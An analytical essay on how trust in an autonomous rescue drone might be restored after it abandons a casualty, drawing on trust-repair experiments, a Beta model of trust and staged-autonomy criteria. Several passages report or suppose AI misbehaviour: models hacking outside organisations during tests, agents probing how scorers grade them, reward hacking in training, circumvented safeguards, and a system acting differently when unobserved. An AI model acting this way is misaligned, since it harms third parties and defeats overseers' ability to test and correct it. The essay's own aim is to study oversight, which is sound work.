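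The explosion experiment, though, seems to contradict the claim that people excuse a single failure of ability. Perceived ability fell by 1.8 points on average after the explosion, about twice as much as perceived benevolence or integrity. The drop was probably this large because participants had seen the partner succeed only once before it failed, so the failure was half of its record. An operator who had watched a drone detect 200 casualties would probably react much less to one miss. None of these experiments gave people a long enough record to test that.

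Participants rated the partner's integrity at 3.2 out of 5 on average after they learned of the choice, slightly above the middle of the scale, so they did not treat it as conclusive proof of bad character. This may be because the partner was open about the choice and had a recognisable reason for it. Trust also changed from mission to mission in the 2023 team study. If a single violation were conclusive, trust should have fallen after the first one and stayed low.

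It is also uncertain how far a judgment about integrity spreads. Nagy cites Lewicki and Brinsfield's argument that people tend to extend such a judgment to other parts of the relationship. The finding that both kinds of violation damaged performance trust equally supports this argument, but the focus groups that would still trust the teammate with tasks are evidence against it.

The theory also gives little guidance on which response works best. Kim and colleagues found that, between people, denial was more effective after integrity violations and apology was more effective after failures of ability. Kox and colleagues note that some studies of robots found the same pattern, but others found the opposite. Even if people treat the two kinds of violation differently, a team cannot assume that the response that works best between people will also work best for a machine.

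### Simulations, low stakes and students

Most of these machines were characters in a game, and people secretly controlled some of them. This setup lets researchers show every participant the same violation, which would be difficult with a real autonomous system, but it also limits what participants can learn about the machine. A real crew could question the developer, read the log and watch the drone on other searches, so their trust might change for reasons these experiments leave out.

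The experiments' low stakes and short duration could distort the results in either direction. No lives were at risk when a robot took a pink triangle, so the experiments may understate how people react when a machine abandons a real casualty. They may also overstate the effect of a single violation, because a player who has known a robot for half an hour has little else to judge it by. A crew with three years of good experience might give one violation less weight, or feel more betrayed by it.

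The participants may also differ from the people who will work with these machines. Kox and colleagues warned that soldiers might understand the choice of the quicker route better than students did, because their training may teach them to put the mission before their own safety. The pilots Lopez and colleagues interviewed expected that they might not lose any trust in an immature machine that acted unethically. A rescue crew could be less forgiving than either group, since stopping for a casualty is central to its job.

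Participants in the explosion experiment also had to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it, so the ratings don't measure whether they would have followed it voluntarily. They liked the partner less after the unethical choice than after the error, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. For the robot partner, willingness averaged 2.5 after the unethical choice and 3.2 after the error. That gap could matter in practice, and 44 people may be too few to distinguish it from chance.

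Across these studies, unethical acts clearly lower trust in a machine teammate, and they probably damage beliefs about its priorities more than errors do. It is less certain that they damage trust more overall, and no study here fairly tests whether trust recovers more slowly after a single unethical act than after a single error.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would present every participant with the same harm and change only its cause. Participants would carry out a simulated flood search with a drone that finds all the hikers. They would then learn that a civilian had lain wounded for hours. One version of the log would show that the camera had failed to detect the person, and the other that the drone had detected the person and flown on to save time. The researchers would measure the drone's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity as soon as participants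 had read the log, before the drone or anyone else responded. This would show the initial damage to trust, which the explosion experiment could not.

Half of each group would then receive a response that has worked after errors, such as an expression of regret with an explanation, and the other half would receive none. The regret and the admission of fault would use the same words in both cases, so only the cause would differ. Everyone would then complete several more missions in which the drone behaved well. A separate group would see no incident, because trust can change over several missions even when nothing goes wrong.

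After each mission, participants would rate the drone and decide whether to delegate the next search to it. Delegating would save them time, but they would lose real money if the drone left someone behind. Their decisions would show whether a fall in trust changes what people do. Participants would return a month later for a final session to test whether any repair of trust had lasted.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those done so far. It would mainly test whether the response helps more after an error than after a violation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in benefit of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary), researchers would need about 126 people in each of the four main groups, or roughly 500 in total. They could begin with students and repeat the experiment with working rescue crews, who would be harder to recruit.

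If trust fell and recovered equally after the error and the violation, rescue services could apply the research on machine errors with much more confidence. If trust fell further after the violation but the response helped just as much, the same remedies would still be worth using, though the crew might need more time. If the response helped only after the error, services would need remedies designed for violations. The researchers could then repeat the experiment, replacing the apology with compensation for the civilian, a verified change to the software or a restriction on the drone's authority.

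## Whether restricting autonomy restores trust or only lowers the trust required

On the morning after the flood, the operator can send the drone out again because it now has to ask before leaving a wounded person, but they may trust it no more than they did the night before. In Webb and Hunt's terms, the restriction lowers the trust the task requires. It may or may not also raise the operator's trust, which matters most when the restriction ends. An operator whose trust has recovered will let the drone decide again, while one who was relying on the restriction will want to keep it.

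Researchers can tell whether a restriction restores trust or only lowers the trust required by removing it and watching what people do next. Some experiments on people and companies include this step, but the most direct experiment with a machine did not measure trust after the restriction ended.

### A robot that gave up some authority

In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) had 30 people search a simulated disaster area with two robots. One, HelperBot, followed the participant's instructions. The other, RescueBot, explored by itself but was supposed to let the participant decide when HelperBot should assist it. About four minutes in, RescueBot overrode that authority by announcing that it would clear an obstacle or rescue a victim and ordering HelperBot to join in before the participant could object.

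RescueBot then promised to do better. Half the participants received only this promise. For the other half, RescueBot also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let participants stop it from calling on HelperBot. Participants rated RescueBot three times by estimating how often it would be reliable, follow directions, make errors and so on. These are the average scores out of 100.

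| Response | Before the overreach | Just after it | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling after both responses. It fell further in the group with reduced authority, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This null result does not rule out an effect of restriction. With 15 people in each group and scores this spread out, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 12 points or more. The overreach had lowered trust by about four points on average, so even a full repair would probably have gone undetected. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from 13 points worse than the promise alone to four points better. That is weak evidence against a large benefit in this game, but a small benefit or a considerable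 harm remains possible.

Nine of the 15 participants who had the button used it to stop RescueBot from commanding HelperBot. Eight of those nine later lifted the restriction at least once, and five imposed it again. Average trust in this group was falling at the time, so lifting the restriction was probably not a sign of forgiveness. Participants may have wanted the robots to work together again because some victims had to be carried by two rescuers. They seem to have used the restriction more to manage the work than to judge RescueBot.

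Kroon suggested that the button reminded people of the overreach and gave them one more thing to deal with. The second explanation has little support, because the group with the button reported only slightly higher workload, and people in that group who reported more work tended to regain more trust. However, that group had only 15 people, so the correlation is weak evidence.

The experiment had other problems. Kroon recruited participants from his own social circle, and most were between 25 and 34. The simulation also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second by the end. Several participants complained that the robots were slow, which could have lowered their ratings of RescueBot regardless of what it had promised. One participant wrote that the robots had acted entirely on the participant's decisions, so not everyone noticed the overreach.

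The most important limit for the flood crew is that Kroon deliberately gave the overreach no moral component, so that the results would not depend on participants' own morals. RescueBot took over a colleague to help with the mission, and nobody suffered for it. The ratings were also about reliability and performance, so they could not have shown a change in what people thought of RescueBot's priorities.

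### Limits that a company offers and limits that others impose

RescueBot appeared to offer its own restriction, whereas the flood crew imposed theirs. This difference matters a good deal when people judge companies and each other. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, tested its effect using what economists call hostage posting, handing over something valuable that one will lose by cheating.

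In their first experiment, Japanese students read a real newspaper report about a manufacturer that had recalled electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. Half then read that the company had invited a committee of researchers and consumers to inspect its factory, and had promised to close the factory if the committee found any deception by management. The other half read that the company had accepted the same terms after the government and consumer groups demanded them. In both versions, the committee found no problems and disbanded, so the constraint had ended before the students judged the company. On a five-point scale, they rated its motives at 3.81 if it had volunteered and 2.77 if it had given in to demands.

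In a second experiment, 307 students read about a fast-food chain that had served chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. This time the students rated the chain before and after reading about the incident, and a third group read nothing about inspections.

| Inspections | Change in perceived motives | Change in perceived ability | Willingness to eat there again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered by the company | −0.02 | −0.12 | 3.73 |
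| Accepted after demands | −0.70 | −0.37 | 3.71 |
| None | −0.86 | −0.45 | 3.33 |

The company's reputation recovered almost completely when it volunteered the inspections, but hardly more than it did without inspections when it accepted them under pressure. Yet students were equally willing to eat there whether the inspections were voluntary or imposed. Those who read about imposed inspections still doubted the company's motives but would buy its food, as one would expect if a constraint lowers the trust people need without restoring trust. The clean inspection results may also have reassured them about the chicken itself. Nakayachi and Watabe suspected that tastes in food and the location of the restaurants might have hidden a difference between the two groups.

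In their third experiment, each of 43 students received 500 yen and could pass any of it to a partner, who would take it to another room, triple it, and then either come back to share everything equally or leave with it all. The partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, first left a wallet and a phone with the student as security, either voluntarily or at the experimenter's request. Students passed on about the same amount in both cases.

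The experimenter then claimed that leaving the belongings had been a mistake and restarted the game without them. Students now passed more money to a partner who had offered the security and less to one who had been told to leave it. The imposed security had worked while it was in place, but it built no trust that lasted after it was removed. A rescue crew that returns authority to a drone after an imposed restriction could easily find that the restriction hasn't restored its trust either.

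These findings support Gillespie and Dietz's prediction that controls increase trust more when an organisation adopts them voluntarily. But the cases of the faulty piano and the chicken from a country with bird flu are closer to accidents than to wrongs, and the partner in the money game had done nothing to lose the students' trust.

Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, studied cases closer to wrongdoing. In some of their experiments, a partner in a game suddenly kept all the money the two players had earned together. In others, a fictional chief executive asked employees to take a pay cut and then broke his promise to refuse dividends. The researchers examined two responses that go beyond words. In penance, offenders accept a penalty for what they did, and in regulation, they accept controls on what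 they do next. Like apologies, both could repair trust, but only to the extent that they led people to believe the offender was repentant.

If that holds for machines, restriction is less likely to restore trust. An ordinary search drone cannot repent, and being restricted by someone else is no evidence of repentance even in a person. Dirks and colleagues also found that people considered signs of repentance less informative after a lapse of integrity than after a lapse of competence. This seems to conflict with another of Gillespie and Dietz's predictions, that controls help more after failures of integrity. Both could still be true, because a control can convince a crew that nobody will be abandoned in future without convincing them that anyone regrets the violation.

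### Rules answer doubts about reliability

*Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust* (Sitkin and Roth, 1993) offers another reason why controls may leave trust low. Organisations often adopt formal rules and contracts when trust is lacking, but earlier research had found that these did not restore it. Sitkin and Roth argued that people want those they trust to be reliable at a particular task and to have values compatible with their own, and that formal rules address only doubts about reliability. They illustrated the theory with organisations' responses to employees with HIV/AIDS.

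The flood crew mostly doubts the drone's values. A rule that the drone must ask before leaving a wounded person ensures that it reliably asks, but doesn't change how low the software ranks a stranger's welfare among its goals. The crew may reasonably wonder which other decisions depend on that ranking. Adding more rules would not resolve this worry, because the crew can write them only for decisions they foresee.

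This argument is stronger for employees than for drones. Rules may be the best tool an employer has, because an employer cannot directly correct an employee's values. A developer can correct the drone's ranking of priorities, which would give the crew a reason for trust that the restriction alone does not. The only change to Kroon's robot was in what it was allowed to do, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a change in its priorities.

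### Who gets the credit for good conduct

If the restricted drone finds ten wounded strangers over the next month and stays with each one until the operator replies, the crew can't conclude that it has improved. The restriction prevents it from leaving, so a drone with terrible priorities would have the same record.

Psychologists call an explanation of someone's behaviour an attribution. People attribute good conduct either to the one who behaved well or to the circumstances, and only the first gives them a reason to trust that party in other circumstances. Restricting the drone's autonomy keeps people safe by making good conduct depend less on the drone, which also makes that conduct poor evidence of how the drone would behave without the restriction.

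Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found this problem between people in experiments published in 2002. When a binding contract required cooperation, people credited the contract rather than their partner, which left trust little chance to develop. Trust dropped once the contract was gone. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the researchers suggested using a nonbinding agreement, such as an informal verbal promise. This kind of agreement makes each side's expectations clear, but nobody can enforce it, so people who keep to it reveal something about their motives.

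This attribution can be unfair between people, since an honest partner might have cooperated without any contract, but it is correct for the drone. The invented probabilities below show how much the crew can learn from good conduct under different arrangements.

| What the crew observes | Chance if the drone's priorities are acceptable | Chance if they are not | Effect on the odds that they are not |
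|---|---|---|---|
| It stays because it cannot leave | 100% | 100% | No change |
| It is free to recommend leaving, and recommends staying in an ordinary case | 99.9% | 90% | Multiplied by 0.90 |
| It is free to recommend leaving, and recommends staying when that would cost a lot of time | 95% | 50% | Multiplied by 0.53 |

Ten obedient stops in the top row give the crew no more evidence about the drone's priorities than one, because the drone has to stop under the restriction. A good recommendation in a hard case is some evidence, since a drone with bad priorities might well have got it wrong. The crew therefore needs to see the drone make choices that the restriction doesn't determine, under conditions where a bad choice can't hurt anyone.

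### Scoring what the drone would have done

One way to get this evidence is to let the drone propose any action while people decide what it does. When it detects a casualty, it records whether it would stay or leave, then circles until the operator replies. The crew can credit the drone for good proposals because nothing restricts what it proposes, and the operator can reject bad ones before they harm the casualty.

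The operator should act on their own decision before seeing the drone's proposal. If they saw it first, they might defer to the drone, as people deferred to the robot in the targeting experiments, and their agreement would then prove nothing.

The percentage of agreement is a poor score, however. Imagine that the drone and the operator make 40 decisions about casualties and agree on 37. In most of those 37 cases, anyone would have stayed. The other three tell the team much more:

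| Case | Operator | Drone's sealed proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a broken leg, while a child is in the water nearby | Stay | Leave for the child |
| An unconscious woman, with the search four minutes behind schedule | Stay | Leave |
| A walker with a grazed hand | Leave | Stay |

The drone may have been right about the child, and its caution over the walker would have wasted only a few minutes. But its proposal to leave the unconscious woman repeats the original violation. A 93% agreement rate would hide this one case, which should keep the drone at its present level of autonomy. Experienced rescuers should review the disagreements without knowing which choice was the operator's. If they assumed the operator was correct, they would penalize the drone for noticing something the operator missed.

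The score is useful only if the software that makes the proposals will also make the decisions later. If a developer adds a separate module to write recommendations, the crew can learn little from good recommendations about the part that will fly the drone. The team also never learns what would have happened if the operator had followed a proposal they didn't follow. It can judge whether leaving for the child was reasonable given the information available, but it would need a simulation to estimate whether the drone would have reached the child in time.

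An ordinary search drone makes the same choice whether or not anyone is scoring it, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone to great lengths to find out how a scorer would grade them. A drone that used a more capable system like that for planning might propose what it expected reviewers to approve, then choose differently once nobody was checking. Its good proposals would be weaker evidence of how it would act unchecked, and the team would need to include cases that the system could not recognise as tests.

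### Loosening one limit at a time

The other way to find out why the drone is behaving well is to remove part of the restriction. If its conduct stays good, the part the team removed cannot have been the reason. The remaining limits still protect people if its conduct gets worse.

Loosening a limit can restore trust only if the limit bears on the priority in doubt. Suppose that, after the flood, the drone may fly only in daylight, must stay within radio range, and must ask before leaving a wounded person. The team might lift the daylight rule first because it seems the least dangerous. A year of flawless night flights would show that the drone can navigate in the dark, but not whether it would abandon a stranger. Of the three rules, only the one about asking bears on that question, so the team would have to loosen it to resolve the doubt.

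The team can loosen the restriction where a mistake would do little harm. For example, the drone could decide for itself whether to leave a casualty when a ground crew is ten minutes behind and automatically receives the casualty's position. The drone would be free to make the wrong choice, but the casualty would wait ten minutes instead of several hours. Because the crew is itself a safeguard, the team would have to be careful about treating good results there as proof of how the drone would act alone in a remote valley.

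Something like a nonbinding agreement could also help if the machine is able to break it. A drone running conventional software cannot break a written rule, so its compliance shows only that the code works. A drone that plans with a language model can disregard an instruction. If the team told it to ask before leaving anyone but did not physically prevent it from leaving, its compliance would be some evidence about how it treats instructions. The team should try this in a simulation before a real casualty is involved.

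The crew should start by scoring the drone's proposals, since a bad proposal harms nobody. But scoring cannot replace loosening the limits, because the operator will eventually have to rely on the drone's decisions and not just read them. The crew should also expect to feel uneasy when a limit is removed. Trust dropped in the contract experiments when the constraint was removed, so nervousness on the first day is more a reaction to the change than a sign that the drone is unreliable. It remains to be decided how many good decisions the drone should make before each limit is loosened.

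### Whether a machine can volunteer a limit

If limits restore trust mainly when someone offers them, a designer might want the drone to offer its own. RescueBot did roughly this when it promised to do better, took a more junior role and gave the participant a button to restrict it further. But Kroon had programmed this response, and RescueBot would have given it after any overreach.

Raub (2004) describes three ways a voluntarily posted hostage can promote trust, and they help show what such an offer lacks. A hostage binds the person who posts it by penalizing betrayal. It can compensate the other party if betrayal happens anyway. It can also signal something about the person that others cannot observe directly.

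A limit on the drone can bind it no matter who proposed the limit, because it depends on whether the software blocks the command to leave. The drone cannot compensate anybody, because it owns nothing. If its offer comes from a script, the offer is not evidence of good priorities, because a drone with bad priorities and the same script would make the same offer. A person giving up their wallet is evidence of honesty because a cheat would have more reason to keep it.

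An offer to accept supervision could be informative if it came from a more advanced machine. Suppose a system could finish a search under close supervision or finish it faster alone, and nobody had trained it to choose either one. If it repeatedly chose supervision even when that set back its assigned goal, the crew would learn something about how it ranked the two. They would still have to consider whether it was accepting a small limit now to gain more authority later. People can post hostages for the same reason, much as a swindler promptly repays a small loan to get a larger one.

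With an ordinary drone, any voluntary step has to come from the developer. The developer could withdraw the function before anyone demanded it, put up money that it would forfeit if another drone abandoned someone, and give the rescue service the power to ground the whole fleet without the developer's consent. Nakayachi and Watabe cite a survey by Paul Slovic about trust in a nuclear power plant, in which the only event that substantially raised trust was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal authority to shut the plant down. The rescue service would have a similar power over the fleet.

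Timing would also matter. In the piano experiment, whether the company volunteered or gave in mattered most to students who had liked it beforehand, and the pattern was similar but weaker in the restaurant experiment. A developer with a good reputation therefore has the most to gain by acting before the rescue service forces it to.

The drone's display should make clear who imposed the limit. The message "The developer has disabled this function" correctly shows the operator whom to credit. "I have decided to ask you first" might raise trust further, but it would do so by crediting the drone with a choice it did not make.

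## How much good conduct should earn back a step of autonomy

Someone has to decide when to loosen the limit on the drone, whoever imposed it. After a month of good searches, the operator may feel ready to let the drone decide about casualties again, because trust recovers with experience. But whether the drone would now stop for a wounded stranger depends on its software, and those searches may provide almost no evidence about that. The rescue service should therefore assess how fast the operator's trust is recovering separately from how much evidence there is that the drone has changed.

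### How quickly trust comes back

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) presents a model that predicts a person's trust in a robot from the robot's successes and failures. The model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones. Their starting values represent what the person expected before working with the robot. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a weight, usually a larger one, to *b*. Predicted trust is a / (a + b), which lies between 0 and 1. The model is called the Beta model after the beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as experience accumulates.

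Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator's totals before the flood are *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. Predicted trust is 8/10, or 0.80. The violation has a weight of 10, which raises *b* to 12 and cuts predicted trust to 8/20, or 0.40. Each clean mission then adds 1 to *a*. After 10 missions predicted trust is 18/30, or 0.60, and after 40 it is 48/60, or 0.80. The first 10 missions restore half of the lost trust, and the rest takes another 30.

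If the robot's reliability stays constant, predicted trust eventually settles. With the same weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would settle at about 0.91, because each failure counts ten times as much as a success.

In this model, a long good record also protects trust. If the drone had flown 200 more clean missions before the flood, the same violation would have lowered predicted trust only from 0.99 to 0.95. The Air Force pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed expected to forgive an immature machine and to hold an unethical act against a mature one, which is nearly the opposite. The model may therefore describe reactions to errors better than reactions to ethical violations.

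Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who each controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automated detector helped them, but it was right only 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. The detector's errors were missed threats and false alarms, and none of them broke a moral norm.

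To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each participant's trust from the other 38 people's data, the participant's own first 10 ratings and one in every 10 after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. But a rescue service can't assume that its operator's trust will follow the curve, because some participants' trust fluctuated widely and four people reported very low trust almost throughout, however well the drones performed.

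We can only guess at the right weights for an ethical violation. If people give little credit for good conduct after a breach of integrity, as Kim and colleagues argued, each clean mission might add only 0.1 to *a*. The operator would then need 400 missions instead of 40 to get back to 0.80.

Trust can also rise without any new missions. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams whose members tell each other how much they trust a robot. Each person compares their own previous trust with a colleague's, then updates their own. An operator who hears that the deputy is confident in the drone may become more confident too, even though both watched the same flights and the conversation added no evidence.

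*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a simulation in which trust did not track performance. The scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score, 73.2, and the lowest rate of task success, 33.4%. A scenario about recovering trust produced the lowest trust score, 38.2, and the highest productivity. In that simulation, a service that returned authority whenever trust reached a set score would have promoted the unreliable robot first. Software agents represented both the people and the robots, so the results follow from the model's assumptions and may not describe any actual crew.

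### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the drone wrongly leaves a wounded person in a proportion *p* of the cases where it has to choose. If the cases are independent, the chance that it makes *n* choices without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could be before this became very unlikely, the team sets the chance at 5% and solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is a cautious limit, not an estimate, since the true rate may be zero.

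The team needs about 3,000 clean cases to get the bound down to 1 in 1,000, but most searches never involve the choice. If one mission in 50 includes both a wounded stranger and a reason to fly on, 3,000 cases will take about 150,000 missions, or almost 290 years for a service that flies 10 a week.

The table combines this calculation with the example of the operator's trust. It assumes that the drone commits no further violations.

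| Clean missions since the flood | Operator's predicted trust | Relevant choices expected | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.2 | No useful limit |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.8 | No useful limit |
| 500 | 0.98 | 10 | About 26% |
| 15,000 | Over 0.99 | 300 | About 1% |
| 150,000 | Over 0.99 | 3,000 | About 0.1% |

By the 40th mission, the operator trusts the drone as much as before the flood. But there is still about a 45% chance that none of those missions required the drone to choose between helping a casualty and continuing its search.

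Rare misconduct can go unnoticed even in a large record. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so someone who checked 3,000 runs at random would have had about a 94% chance of finding none.

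Even that rate is hard to interpret, because it includes runs in properly sealed tests, where a model cannot reach an outside system. The rate among runs where a model had the opportunity must have been higher. The rescue service would have the same problem if it divided the drone's violations by all its flights, including those over empty fields.

Records can also be incomplete. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents. A flight by the drone should not count as clean if its log is missing or damaged.

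The rule of three may be too pessimistic because it ignores any knowledge of how the drone works. The developer may know exactly what it changed. If a separate monitor now blocks every command to leave a detected casualty, engineers can inspect its code, and a few dozen tests may be enough to confirm that it works. Inspecting a large neural network provides much weaker evidence, so the team then has to rely more on the number of cases.

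### Staging the choice that matters

Routine missions can restore the operator's trust long before they justify it, so the service has to stage the relevant choice. It can put volunteers or dummies in a flooded field, or use a simulator to feed the drone's software images, orders and battery readings from an invented search. If each simulated case takes one minute, a single computer can run 3,000 in 50 hours. A field team that stages 10 a day would need 300 days, so most cases will have to be simulated. A smaller number of field tests can show whether the simulator is realistic.

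The cases must differ from each other, because 3,000 repetitions of one scene are really one case for a drone with conventional software.

The upper bound also applies only to the mix of cases the team tested. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 involve a badly injured person and a delay of a few seconds, which almost any software would handle correctly. Then only 100 resemble the flood, and 100 clean results put the upper bound for those at about 3%. The team should count the hard cases separately and base its decision on them. Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

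Someone also has to decide which choices count as violations, since a drone can have a good reason to leave one casualty for another. Experienced rescuers should decide what is acceptable in each case before they see what the drone did, or they may make excuses for it.

### Conditions for each step

The drone starts at the first of the four steps, where it only reports a casualty and the operator decides what to do. The number of cases it must handle well to earn each later step should depend on how often a person would stop a bad choice.

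Suppose the service will accept at most one wrongful abandonment in 1,000 relevant choices, counting the operator's mistakes as well as the drone's. In training, it inserts bad recommendations and finds that operators miss 5% of them when the drone has to wait for approval and 20% when the drone acts unless someone objects. At the fourth step, nobody can stop the drone in time. Dividing 1 in 1,000 by the share of bad choices that operators miss gives the highest violation rate the service can allow the drone, and the rule of three then gives the number of clean cases required.

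| Step the drone would gain | Bad choices that nobody stops | Highest allowable violation rate | Clean relevant cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Proposes and waits | 5% | 2% | 150 |
| 3. Acts unless vetoed | 20% | 0.5% | 600 |
| 4. Acts and reports | 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |

These figures are invented, and the service should use its own. The number of clean cases needed depends heavily on how carefully people check the drone. If tired operators miss half the bad recommendations at the second step, the drone needs 1,500 clean cases for that step instead of 150. The calculation also assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the drone's, but a dark, blurred picture might mislead both, so the numbers are minimums.

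The limit of 1 in 1,000 is debatable. If experienced operators wrongly leave one casualty in 200, the limit would keep the decision with them even when the drone might make fewer mistakes. A limit that matched their record would require about 600 clean cases at the fourth step. But an operator's lapse affects one search, while a software fault can recur across the fleet. The service may also want a person to decide, regardless of the test results, because a person can explain the decision to the family afterwards.

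The number of cases is only one condition for each step.

| Step the drone would gain | Test before it starts | Who signs | What sends it back to step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Proposes and waits | The developer has corrected the known cause, and the drone stops when the team replays the original footage | The team leader and the operator | It recommends leaving someone without an acceptable reason |
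| 3. Acts unless vetoed | Operators have shown in drills that they can veto a bad choice in time, and the countdown starts only when the message arrives | The head of the rescue service and an outside tester | It announces an unacceptable departure, even if someone vetoes it |
| 4. Acts and reports | The drone sends every casualty's position at once, including in tests with a poor radio link | The same two people, after consulting the communities where the drone will fly | It leaves someone without an acceptable reason or fails to report a casualty it detected |

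The operator should be able to refuse a promotion, since they have to work with the drone, but their confidence should not be enough to grant one. The team leader should not sign alone either, because a faster drone makes the leader's results look better. The signatories should write down their judgments before discussing them, so that one person's confidence does not influence the others.

A single unacceptable choice should send the drone back, even though it does not prove that the violation rate is too high. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the drone would still have about a 10% chance of at least one violation in its first 100 relevant choices. Casualties should not bear the risk while the team investigates whether the violation was due to chance or to something the tests missed. The drone should return to the first step, because at the second it would still give the operator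 recommendations that the team has reason to doubt.

Research on errors suggests that allowing a few violations before acting would also be bad for trust. Esterwood reports that after a warehouse robot had made three errors, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. The errors were wrongly chosen boxes rather than ethical violations, and the study measured these perceptions only once, so it cannot show when the damage became hard to repair.

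The service should also lower the drone's step when the people overseeing it become less reliable, even if the drone hasn't changed. If drills show that operators now miss 40% of bad announcements, the third step is twice as risky as the service assumed.

### What an update resets

The Beta model and the rule of three both assume that the machine stays the same. Guo and Yang list the assumption of constant ability as a limitation of their model. A drone that receives new software every month breaks this assumption, so strictly speaking its count of clean cases should return to zero after each update.

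Applying that rule to every change would discourage the developer from fixing anything. The service can instead run each new version through all the stored cases. If the update changes only the battery display and the drone makes the same choice in every case, the drone can stay at its current step. If the update affects how the drone detects people, ranks its goals or plans its route, the drone should return to the first step until it passes new cases that the developer has not seen.

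An urgent security update may need to be installed before anyone can test it. The drone can still fly that day, provided the operator makes every decision about casualties.

An update can also make the operator's doubts out of date. If the developer has actually replaced the faulty ranking, the violation came from software that no longer runs, and an operator whose trust is at 0.40 may be trusting the drone too little. The Beta model keeps the violation in *b* permanently. Giving the operator the new test results and letting them reconsider would be more accurate than waiting for 40 missions to outweigh an old fault.

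If the drone began leaving casualties only after a particular update, the developer can sometimes reinstall the previous version. The team can then use that version's record again, as long as the drone's sensors have not changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar step in training a model. In February 2026 the company noticed that the model was earning rewards by fooling the training process, so it discarded three days of training, changed the tasks involved and resumed from a version that had not yet learned to do this.

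### How two AI companies returned authority

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI systems' work and then restored part of it. Their reports on these decisions show what evidence the companies accepted as sufficient for restoring the work, but they do not measure how much anyone trusted the systems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is about an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Anthropic's report covers cybersecurity evaluations, which test a model's hacking ability, and reinforcement learning environments, where a model learns from rewards on practice tasks.

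| System | What the company paused | What it restored | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use | Limited internal use | New tests based on the incidents, further training, monitoring of whole sessions and more control for users |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | External tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Both kinds | Software that detects and blocks attempts to leave the test, stronger isolation and new rules for outside testers |
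| Anthropic's higher-risk training | Work on unreleased models, for several weeks | Most of the training | A similar detector, with some environments still waiting for manual review or a newer detector |

Both companies stopped the work before they finished investigating. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It identified the three incidents the next day.

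OpenAI's entry test, like a replay of the flood footage, recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved and ran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might act differently in a replay, because of randomness and because the company could not reconstruct each situation perfectly.

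This test was mainly about the monitor. It gave OpenAI reason to expect that someone would stop the model in time, so the work requires less trust. The further training aimed to change the model itself. OpenAI had found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them for longer. The restored arrangement is closest to the drone's third step, since the model acts by itself but the monitor can pause it and prompt the user to look.

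OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access. Putting an upper bound on the rate of circumvention would require knowing how many sessions gave the model a reason to get around the safeguards. The report also covers only one use of one model during that period. In the same month, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face.

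Anthropic's approach to training was closer to the conditions proposed for the drone, because it set different requirements for different environments. It had tried something similar in April, before the July incidents. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them, and each needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

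At the approval stage of that process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning. A rescue service could require anyone who overrules a failed test to give a written reason and get a second signature.

Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. An organisation that does not expect to restrict a system has little reason to write down in advance how it would return authority.

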